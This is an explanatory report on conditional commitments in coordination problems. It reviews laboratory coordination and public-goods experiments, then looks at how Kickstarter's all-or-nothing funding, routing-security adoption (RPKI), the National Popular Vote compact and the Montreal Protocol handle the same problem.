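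In the same climate example, Heitzig notes that the cuts with the highest total welfare are outside the core, but mistakenly says that they can still be a Nash equilibrium. With his numbers, these cuts would give a payoff of 0 to the first country, which can cut emissions cheaply but suffers least from climate damage. That country would get 5.5 without any commitments, so by his first theorem the cuts cannot be an equilibrium.

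The theorems assume that players prefer to contribute less themselves and never lose when others contribute more. The core may be empty, and then no strong equilibrium exists, although Heitzig proved that it is nonempty for some common types of payoff. He leaves open what happens when players don't know one another's payoffs. He presents conditional commitments as useful where strong enforcement is lacking, yet his mechanism works only if the promised contributions are binding. For countries, he suggests domestic laws that refer to one another, but a later parliament could repeal them.

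Strong equilibrium also does not establish that people will stand by their conditions. If one of the five players submits a function that promises nothing, the others' step functions reduce everyone's contributions to zero, so she has no reason to do it. But the remaining four could then submit new functions and get 0.6 each. Heitzig's equilibrium concept allows groups to change their promises together, but not to respond after someone else has changed hers. A player who expects the other four to submit new functions can safely refuse to contribute.

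## What laboratory experiments have found

Theory does not settle which of several equilibria people will reach, or whether they will carry out threats that hurt themselves. Economists have studied both questions by paying volunteers, usually students, according to how they do in games.

### Groups that slide to the safe choice

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt with several levels of cooperation. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, ten times. Each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of her own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

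Any level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it. In the first round about a third of the students chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round 72% chose 1, and all seven groups had a minimum of 1. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that rational players will find the equilibrium that pays everyone most. Crawford (1991) argued in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that uncertainty about what others would do drove the results, and that theories of adaptation explain them better than the usual refinements of equilibrium.

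Van Huyck and his colleagues then removed the cost of effort, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, and almost all the students chose it. When they restored the cost, the groups soon slid back to 1. This supports the idea that people cooperate once they can do so without risking a loss if others don't, but it also suggests that they may not continue without that protection.

Group size mattered too. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

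### Talking first

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let one or both members of a pair announce what they would do, without holding them to it. In one of their games, two cooperators got 1,000 each, a lone cooperator got nothing, and defecting always gave 800, so a player should cooperate only if she is at least 80% sure her partner will too.

Pairs consistently reached the better outcome when both players could send messages. *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, a later study in which players signed an oath to tell the truth, reports that about 65% of outcomes were efficient when only one player could send messages. Aumann's objection to cheap talk does not apply here because a defector's payoff is fixed.

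In a second type of game, which had an additional cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. The effect of communication therefore depends on details of the payoffs, which supports Avramopoulos's doubt that anyone could predict the effect of a non-binding vote.

### Waiting as a signal

An extra option can help players coordinate even without enforcement. In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) studied groups of four in which each player got 55 if all four cooperated. A defector always got 45, and anyone who cooperated when another player defected got 5. Cooperating therefore makes sense only for a player who is at least 80% sure that all three others will too.

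Jin and colleagues added an earlier stage in which each player could either defect for good or wait, at no cost. Players who waited learned whether anyone had defected, then made their own choice. The argument that everyone will cooperate has three steps, and assumes that players will not hurt others when they gain nothing by it:

- A player who has waited should never cooperate after somebody has defected, because she would get 5 instead of 45.
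- A player who intends to defect whatever happens should do so immediately. She gets 45 either way, but if she waits, others may cooperate and end up with 5.
- Defecting immediately is then worse than waiting. A player who waits can still get 45 if somebody defects, and she gets 55 if nobody does.

Waiting, then cooperating only if everyone else has waited, looks much like X in the voting game. But no penalty stops a player from waiting and then defecting, and all four doing so is still an equilibrium. The experiment therefore tests whether people act as iterated weak dominance predicts, and the vote also depends on their doing so.

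In the main comparison, Jin and colleagues had 21 groups play the ordinary game and another 21 play with the delay option, for 15 rounds each. Groups reached full cooperation 14% of the time in the ordinary game and more than 60% with the delay. Average payoffs rose from 42.4 to 49.6. Always defecting guaranteed 45, which was more than players of the ordinary game earned on average.

More than 70% of players with the delay option followed the predicted plan. About 15% defected immediately, and about 10% waited and then defected.

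The results were weaker when the researchers reshuffled the groups every round. The delay option raised the rate of full cooperation by about 17 percentage points, from less than 1%, but the average payoff was 43.7, still below the safe 45. More groups succeeded, but more people also cooperated in groups that failed. Some of the success in the fixed groups probably came from members getting to know each other.

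To test the assumption about not hurting others, the researchers also asked 160 of the students to choose between 15 points each for themselves and another person, or 15 for themselves and 5 for the other person. Ninety per cent chose the equal split and expected others to do so. They followed the predicted plan 68% of the time, compared with 23% for students who did neither, though there were only eight of those.

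Two variations help explain what made the delay work. In one, players announced a first choice and could then change it freely, a form of cheap talk. Groups reached full cooperation about 19 percentage points less often than with the delay, though with 12 groups in each treatment the gap could be due to chance. In the other, players could commit early to cooperating but not to defecting, which did not significantly improve on the ordinary game. Early cooperators still depended on all three other players, which fits the argument that separate, unconditional commitments do little in groups of more than two.

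### Binding agreements among four people

Kosfeld and colleagues tested their model of voluntary organisations in the laboratory. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, each with 20 points per round. Every point contributed gave each player 0.4 points in the low-return version and 0.65 in the high-return version. As in the model, players first said whether they were willing to join, and the agreement took effect only if all the willing players approved it. Its members then automatically contributed all 20 points and shared a cost of 2 points.

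The table gives the payoffs if outsiders contribute nothing, and how often the willing players went ahead.

| | Two willing | Three willing | All four willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return: payoff to a member | 15 | 23.3 | 31.5 |
| Low return: payoff to an outsider | 36 | 44 | – |
| Low return: agreements approved | 3% | 23% | 69% |
| High return: payoff to a member | 25 | 38.3 | 51.5 |
| High return: payoff to an outsider | 46 | 59 | – |
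| High return: agreements approved | 38% | 37% | 91% |

If nobody contributes, everyone gets 20. Selfish players should therefore approve any agreement among three or more people in the low-return version, and among two or more in the high-return version. Players usually rejected these agreements unless all four had joined. In the low-return version, 83% of the agreements that passed included everyone, although the strict equilibrium had only three members. In the high-return version, 68% included everyone, although the strict equilibrium had only two. The large agreements were not accidental, since players who joined mostly expected everyone else to join too.

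Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfairness. This is plausible because an outsider in the low-return version gets nearly twice as much as a member of a three-person agreement. But members also gave up less by rejecting an agreement than the theory assumes, because people contributed something even without one. In the low-return version they gave 4.2 points on average after an agreement failed, which works out to a payoff of about 22.5, compared with 23.3 for a member of a three-person agreement. In the high-return version, a member who rejected the agreement gave up about 5 points. Because the group stayed together, a rejection might also persuade the holdout to join in the next round, so people who met only once might be less willing to refuse.

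The possibility of an agreement more than doubled average contributions in the low-return version, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. In the high-return version they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, because people already contributed a lot without any institution, and that rise could be chance. When an agreement failed in that version, contributions dropped to 8.5.

Members in these treatments could not break their promises. In a separate test, Kosfeld and colleagues let members cheat and fined those who did. Players learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar.

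### Agreements among ten people

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, 2010) used a game equivalent to the earlier ten-country emissions game, with all payoffs multiplied by 50. Each player got ten times the group's total contribution minus the square of her own. Selfish players would each contribute 5 and get 475. If all ten contributed 50, each would get 2,500.

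Five hundred students took part, a hundred in each of five treatments, in fixed groups of ten that played for ten rounds:

| Arrangement | Average members | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 12.3 | 905 |
| Members contribute what is best for them jointly | 3.5 | 12.1 | 959 |
| Members contribute half as much as that | 3.2 | 8.5 | 727 |
| Members each propose a minimum and the lowest binds them | 5.1 | 14.8 | 1,060 |
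| The same rule, with all ten players obliged to take part | 10 | 22.1 | 1,419 |

Theory predicts that an agreement requiring the best joint contribution will attract three members, and average membership was close to that. Halving the required contribution should have raised membership to six, since members would have to give less. Membership did not rise, so the group contributed less.

More people joined when members could propose the minimum contribution. Joining probably felt safer because they could propose a low figure after seeing how many others had joined. But larger agreements settled on lower contributions relative to what would have been best for their members.

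The treatment in which all ten had to take part is a good test of weak dominance because proposing 50 is weakly dominant there. A low proposal matters only if it is the lowest, and then it hurts everyone, including the person who made it. Proposals rose over time, but contributions in the last five rounds averaged only 27.5, a little over half of the optimum. Some groups reached the optimum, while in others a few members kept proposing low minimums, which held down everyone's contributions. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Henrik Orzen in which groups of four often reached full efficiency by the end under the same rule.

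The same researchers later concluded in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014) that voluntary coalitions are less effective than compulsory ones, because higher participation comes with weaker commitments. Changing how members vote on their commitments does not seem to solve this. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) found no significant difference in welfare between unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority.

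### Refund bonuses

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested a mechanism related to Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract. Groups of ten students had two minutes to pledge money towards a project that needed 300 experimental dollars, and two projects were always open at the same time. Each student knew only what a project was worth to her, a random amount between 20 and 100. If pledges fell short, everyone got her money back. In some campaigns, the refund came with a bonus of 20% of the amount pledged, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

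| Offer if the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| Refund plus 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21.4 |
| Refund plus 20% on early pledges | 67.0% | 50 | 12.8 |

The group's combined value was at least 469 in every case, so every project was worth funding and any failure was due to a lack of cooperation. Without a bonus, more than half of the campaigns missed the target, even though students paid nothing if a project failed. This shows that a free, conditional pledge is not enough when people can free ride. In these failed campaigns, 22% of students pledged nothing, compared with about 8% in failed campaigns that offered a bonus.

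In theory, sponsors never pay bonuses on worthwhile projects, but in the experiment they paid them on a third or more of campaigns. The bonuses removed the worst outcomes, in which few people pledged, but players still had to work out who would pay how much. With a bonus on all pledges, players also waited to pledge. In the typical campaign that came near its target, a single player could first profitably close the gap with only about ten seconds left. With a bonus on early pledges, that point came about halfway through.

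Whether a sponsor should offer a bonus depends on these details. If she collects 300 for a project that costs her 273, she would make an average of 15.4 per campaign without a bonus, 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges and 16.4 with a bonus on early pledges. The bonus on early pledges roughly covers its own cost. Contributors gain more, because more projects go ahead.

Cason and colleagues also tried smaller and fixed bonuses. All of them raised the funding rate, from 43.5% to between 48% and 63%, though not every increase was statistically significant. A 10% bonus on early pledges raised it only to 49%.

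Their results build on two earlier studies. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) found that people responded to the incentives as predicted but made systematic errors, consistent with theories in which people are more likely to make mistakes that cost them little. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) found that the gains exceeded the cost of the bonuses.

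These experiments assumed that contributors knew what a project was worth to them. In *Signaling Quality* (2024), Cason and colleagues considered backers who cannot judge a project's quality. Someone with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus, so offering one signals quality. Their experiment supported this idea. An insurer's willingness to cover adopters of a new technology might reassure them in the same way.

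### Would players go without insurance?

None of these experiments offered insurance or a vote in the form Avramopoulos proposed. Kosfeld and colleagues came closest to his vote when all four players had joined and had to decide unanimously whether to bind themselves. Voting yes is weakly dominant there. In the last five rounds of the low-return version, 94% of these votes passed. If players voted independently, each would have voted yes about 98.5% of the time. At that rate, a vote among ten people would pass 86% of the time and a vote among a hundred only 21%.

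These rates also cast doubt on the prediction that everyone will cooperate without buying cover. Suppose an insurer sold cover in the four-player game that Jin and colleagues used, charging a premium of 1 and paying 42 to an insured cooperator if anyone defected. An insured cooperator would get 54 if all four cooperated and 46 otherwise, so cooperating with cover would always beat the 45 from defecting. Cover would be worth buying for any cooperator who thought the chance of a defection was above 2.4%. With three partners who each cooperated 98.5% of the time, that chance would be about 4.5%, so a sensible player would keep her cover.

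She would still cooperate, so the group would get most of the benefit. The insurer would lose money, because it would pay out about 1.9 per policy on average and collect only 1. A premium of 5 and a payout of 46 would work better. Cooperating with cover would still always beat defecting, but cover would be worth buying only if the chance of a defection was more than about 11%. Experienced players might then do without it. An experiment could test this by varying the premium and recording how many people cooperated and how many bought cover.

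### Larger groups and less certain payoffs

Most of these groups had four or ten members, while the Internet has tens of thousands of networks. The evidence on how much group size matters is mixed. Detemple and Kosfeld's results for groups of eight and twelve suggest that the success of four-person groups does not extend to larger groups, but Cason and colleagues cite research showing that providing a public good can be as hard for 10 people as for 40 or 100.

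The players in most of the experiments also had identical payoffs and knew them exactly. Private information need not prevent coordination. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied pairs who wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and neither player knew how strong the other's preference was. When players could send a message, about 80% reported the strength of their preference truthfully. But they had nothing like an insurer's payout to gain by exaggerating, so the result is weak evidence of whether firms would report their costs honestly.

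Students in these experiments also usually played 10 to 20 rounds, so they could learn from failures that cost them a few cents. A network operator may get only one attempt, and mistakes may be expensive.

The experimenters' computers also recorded every choice correctly and paid every amount due, so almost none of this evidence concerns imperfect enforcement. Dannenberg and colleagues mention one exception, an experiment by David McEvoy and others in which coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for third-party enforcement. Theory predicted that this would help, but average contributions to the public good fell.

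## Crowdfunding, routing security and interstate compacts

Crowdfunding, an agreement among American states and some treaties already use something close to Avramopoulos's vote. Internet networks, whose problems prompted his theory, have taken a different approach. It is easier to describe how these institutions work than how much they have achieved, because nobody can observe the same backers, networks or governments without them.

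### All-or-nothing crowdfunding

Suppose ten people each value a book at 60, printing costs 400, and the author asks each of them to pay 40 in advance. If all ten pay, each gains 20. If anyone holds back, the author spends the money on preparations and never prints the book, so those who paid lose 40. Anyone who doesn't pay gains and loses nothing. This is a stag hunt, and paying makes sense only for someone at least two-thirds sure that all the others will pay.

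Crowdfunding sites use two funding models, which *Choice of Design in Crowdfunding* (2016) calls Keep-it-All and All-or-Nothing. Under Keep-it-All, the creator keeps whatever comes in. Kickstarter, the largest site, has used All-or-Nothing for every campaign since it opened in 2009. Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?* explains that the creator sets a goal and a deadline of up to 60 days and can't change either after launch. The site charges backers only if pledges reach the goal in time.

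In the example, a pledger now gets 20 if everyone pledges and 0 otherwise, so pledging weakly dominates staying out. Kickstarter takes 5% and its payment processor another 3 to 5%, but only from successful campaigns. If backers had to pay a fee even when a campaign failed, pledging would no longer be weakly dominant, just as voting isn't when it takes time or effort.

Crowdfunding backers can cancel until the deadline, so their pledges become binding only then. No inspector needs to check who cooperated, because cooperating means paying and the payment processor can see the payments.

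Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on what people get without pledging. Suppose eight pledges are enough to print the book. If only backers receive copies, a ninth person still gains 20 by pledging. But if the author will also put the text online, and reading it there is worth 50, someone who expects eight others to pledge does better by not pledging. Many campaigns fall in between. A board game, for example, may reach the shops a year later, when cautious customers can judge its quality before buying.

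Creators can also relaunch a failed project as often as they like. Relaunching helps when backers merely failed to coordinate, but it encourages free riders to wait for a second attempt.

At the start of 2026, Kickstarter's overall success rate was 42.74%, with 292,605 successes and 391,957 failures, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Kickstarter Statistics (2026)* (2026), citing Kickstarter's own figures. The rate was 69% for comics, 52% for games and 25% for technology.

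These figures cover all campaigns since 2009, and recent campaigns have done better. Kickstarter's *Stats* showed 257,336 successes and 364,448 failures in April 2024, so about 56% of the campaigns that ended between the two counts succeeded. The all-or-nothing rule can't explain the improvement, because it didn't change. The choice of projects and the help their creators get may matter more. Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025) reports a success rate of nearly 80% in its Open Calls, rounds that supported about 1,500 creators in 2025.

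The April 2024 figures also show how far campaigns got:

| Share of the goal pledged | Campaigns | Share of all finished campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56,362 | 9% |
| 1–20% | 238,871 | 38% |
| 21–40% | 37,997 | 6% |
| 41–60% | 17,096 | 3% |
| 61–80% | 7,498 | 1% |
| 81–99% | 6,622 | 1% |
| Goal reached | 257,336 | 41% |

Few campaigns ended in the middle. About 95% of the campaigns that got past 60% of their goal succeeded. A game with two stable outcomes would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of popular projects and projects that hardly anyone wanted. On Kickstarter, unlike in Cason and colleagues' laboratory campaigns, nobody knows how many of the failed projects were worth funding.

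Success rates by category don't show whether free riding causes campaigns to fail. Journalism, which people can often read without paying, had a success rate of 23.5% in 2024, but technology, which mostly sells gadgets to its backers, had almost the same rate.

The rule protects backers if too few others pledge, but not if the creator fails to deliver. Kickstarter's *A project I backed isn't able to fulfill* says that backers form a contract with the creator, that rewards are not guaranteed, and that a creator who has spent the money may be unable to refund it. PC Gamer's *Kickstarter updates its terms of use to address failed projects* notes that Kickstarter is not a party to the contract. A disappointed backer would therefore have to pursue the creator directly, usually over a sum too small to justify a lawsuit.

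Mollick (2015), in *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, surveyed 47,188 backers and estimated that about 9% of funded projects failed to deliver, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. Few signs at the time of funding indicated which projects would fail. At that rate, a backer who pays 40 for a book they value at 60 can expect to gain 14.6 instead of 20. Pledging is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below one in three.

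Kickstarter imposes some penalties of its own. Smith (2025), in *Kickstarter has Outlined its 2025 Roadmap of Platform Updates*, reports that the site had begun notifying backers of serious failures to deliver and may bar the creators responsible from launching new projects. The threat of a ban matters little to a creator who plans only one project.

When only backers receive the product, all-or-nothing funding meets the definition of a coordination mechanism in the same way as the vote. It adds an option that nobody has to take, and eliminating weakly dominated strategies leaves everyone pledging. The definition doesn't apply when non-backers can also enjoy what is funded, because the basis game is then not a stag hunt.

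### Routing security without a vote

In 2016 Avramopoulos asked why Wikipedia had flourished while defences against routing attacks had not spread. Networks have since adopted a more modest defence than S-BGP. The holder of a block of Internet addresses signs a public record, called a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), naming the network entitled to announce that block. Other networks can then check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict, which is called route origin validation.

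Kentik (2025), a company that monitors networks, points out that signed records are useless if only a few networks reject invalid routes. Rejecting invalid routes is also pointless if no address holders have signed. This coordination problem therefore resembles a stag hunt, except that the first movers lose little. Address holders can sign easily, and a few large networks can protect many others by checking routes.

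Signing routes has spread much faster than rejecting invalid ones. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that in May 2024 signed records covered most routes under IPv4, the older addressing system, for the first time. By February 2026, valid records covered 60.3% of them, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the registry that hands out Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. APNIC also found that only 26.6% of the points from which it measured were on networks that reject invalid routes. It attributes the gap to private incentives, because signing carries little risk, whereas an operator that starts rejecting routes may cut off legitimate traffic, including its own customers'.

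Insurance against too few others joining would not remove that worry, because the operator fears its own mistakes. A vote would not help the holders of some unsigned addresses either. MANRS's *Recap* (2025) summarises research by Cecilia Testart, who attributed the lack of records for 27.2% of IPv4 address blocks to old allocations, organisational decisions and lack of awareness.

The sharpest change came in China, where the share of routes with signed records jumped from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The country's national Internet registry published the records, mostly for the big state-owned operators. Kentik gives no reason for the move. The speed of the change and the registry's role suggest central direction, though the operators may also have wanted the protection. No conditional pledge was involved.

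Checking is even more concentrated. In *RScope (or RoVista+)*, Li, Xu and Chung (2026) tested 21,827 networks. Of these, 2,942 (13%) were fully protected from invalid routes, but only 1,127 blocked the routes themselves. The rest relied on an upstream provider. When the American provider Comcast rejected an invalid route, 94 networks lost access to that route at the same moment.

If a few dozen large providers decide the result, an agreement among them would be far easier to organise than one among 50,000 equal networks, and one holdout among the small networks would hardly matter.

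Li and colleagues' method also shows that a third party can check who cooperates, which both of Avramopoulos's mechanisms require. The researchers announced addresses from their own network and published a correct record for them. They then sent a false record to just one of the servers that networks use to check routes. Any network that used that server and rejected invalid routes lost contact with the researchers. They could tell from the timing whether a network did its own checking, because networks protected by the same provider lost contact together, while those that checked for themselves lost it at different times.

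An insurer would need to make the same distinction before paying, because a network that free rides on its provider's checks looks protected too.

MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), a voluntary programme whose member networks agree to follow a set of security practices, comes closest to the kind of institution Avramopoulos had in mind. It had 1,293 participants in November 2025, and routing incidents had fallen by 53% in two years. MANRS does not compare its members with similar networks outside the programme, and signing and checking were spreading at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

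MANRS also lacks two features of the vote. A member's promise does not depend on how many others join, and a member that breaks it pays no fine. MANRS's *Community Survey Results* (2026) describes a survey in which the programme proposed to strengthen its auditing and compliance criteria, and researchers at SIDN Labs have built prototype tests that could automate some of the checks on members. MANRS therefore adds an option that networks can decline, but nothing in its design makes defecting a dominated strategy.

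Governments have considered mandatory rules. In 2024 the FCC, the American communications regulator, proposed requiring broadband providers to draw up routing security plans and nine of the largest to file progress data every quarter.

Private returns and the decisions of a few large organisations seem to have done more than binding commitments. This partly contradicts Avramopoulos, who doubted that technical changes alone would get the Internet unstuck, but it fits his view that technologies designed to reward early adopters tend to be modest. For example, an attacker can still get past origin validation by keeping the rightful origin and forging the rest of the path.

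BGPsec, the successor to S-BGP, would protect the whole path, but only if every network along it takes part. This is much closer to the stag hunt that Avramopoulos described, and adoption remains stalled, with hardly any network using BGPsec.

A less demanding alternative has started to spread. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and other networks can reject paths that don't fit these lists. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that about 0.5% of networks had such lists early in 2026. By July the share was 2.54%, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). The growth followed the registries' decisions to offer the service.

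IPv6, Avramopoulos's other example, has also made progress without a binding vote. By Google's measurements, a little under half of its users connected over IPv6 in 2025, up from about a tenth at the start of 2016. Mobile operators with millions of new customers and too few IPv4 addresses had a reason to switch regardless of what others did, particularly once they could translate traffic for websites that had not switched. Some governments also pushed for the change. China has a national IPv6 strategy, and its first national exchange point, where networks connect to one another, promotes the strategy with APNIC's help (APNIC, 2026).

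### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins that state. A state that wanted the winner of the national popular vote to become president would achieve little by being the only one to give that candidate its electoral votes. It would sometimes have to support a candidate its own voters had rejected, usually without changing the result.

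The compact solves this problem with a conditional pledge. Each member passes a law promising its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the law has no effect until members together hold at least 270 electoral votes. The compact governs an election only if it has reached that total by 20 July of the election year, according to *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* (2026) by National Popular Vote, the campaign behind the compact.

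The compact had 209 electoral votes when Maine joined in 2024. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*), and the compact now has 19 members, counting the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes. After nearly 20 years, it is still 48 short of the 270 it needs to take effect.

The threshold has let states join early without giving anything up, but it has not brought the compact into force. One reason may be that the game is not a stag hunt for every state. Most of the members that had joined by 2024 were blue states, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. Republican-leaning states may think the present system favours their party, and swing states get most of the candidates' attention under it. The campaign's suggested route to 270 electoral votes includes the swing states of Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin,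 whose voters would have to prefer an equal say to the outsized one they have now.

The compact does not leave non-member states unaffected, either. If no state joins, the old system continues unchanged, so the compact meets the formal condition on payoffs. But once members hold 270 electoral votes, they decide the election, and a state that stayed out loses its electoral influence. That state is as well off as before only if it is content with a national vote.

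Compliance would be easy to check because states cast their electoral votes in public. Enforcement is less certain, because a state, unlike a player in a stag hunt, might be tempted to break its promise even if the others kept theirs. Donald Trump won the popular vote in 2024, so the compact, had it been in force, would have required its mostly Democratic members to vote for him. He won that election without their votes, but if the national vote and the existing system favoured different candidates, members could change the result by breaking their promise.

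To prevent this, the compact delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a presidential term until the next president has qualified. For this to work, courts would have to uphold the rule, perhaps within weeks. The America First Policy Institute's *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* (2026), which opposes the compact, predicts legal and constitutional challenges as soon as it takes effect. Until then, nobody can know whether the commitment is binding in practice.

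### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It was to take effect in 1989 if at least 11 governments had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of these chemicals. The consumption threshold mattered more than the number of governments, because a dozen small countries could have ratified the treaty without making much difference.

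A threshold only determines when a treaty takes effect. Since everyone benefits from the ozone layer, countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could still have benefited from members' efforts without contributing, and factories could have moved to those countries. The protocol therefore required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later restricted other trade with them.

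This can change the problem in the earlier ten-country emissions game. Suppose each member also stops trading with each outsider, and each country in the pair loses 5 as a result.

| Countries already in the treaty | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining, no trade measures | −1.5 | −7.5 | −12 | −17.5 | −31.5 |
| Gain from joining, with trade measures | −16.5 | −2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

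Without trade measures, joining becomes less attractive as the treaty grows. Trade measures turn this free-riding problem into a stag hunt, in which a country should join only if enough others do. Here, it should join once six others have, because it would lose more trade by staying out. If the treaty has four or fewer members, joining is worse than it would be without trade measures, since it would cut the country off from most of its trading partners.

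Signing is then safe if the treaty takes effect only with seven members. Seven members would get 12.5 each, compared with 9.5 without a treaty, and the other three would gain by joining them. The trade measures and the threshold each solve a problem that the other does not. Barrett, who had shown that self-enforcing treaties tend to be small, later argued that the trade restrictions were central to the protocol's success.

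Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Governments report their own production and consumption, but scientists can check those reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they discovered that emissions of CFC-11, a controlled chemical, had been rising although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Air samples can therefore reveal cheating, but they identify a region more easily than a factory.

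Like the compact, the protocol meets the formal condition on payoffs, because the trade measures have no effect if nobody joins. In practice it worked partly by penalizing countries that stayed out. A country that relied on imported CFCs and worried little about the ozone layer was worse off than if the treaty had never existed, much like the diner whose table the Punishing Mediator gives away. Since the early 1990s, a fund has made joining easier by paying developing countries' costs, but Avramopoulos's definition also excludes subsidies.

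It's hard to say how much the treaty's design contributed to its success. American regulators estimated in the 1980s that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so the largest participant may not have needed assurance that others would cut too. Chemical companies also found substitutes more cheaply than many had expected. If these advantages were decisive, the same rules might achieve much less for greenhouse gases, which are far more expensive to replace.
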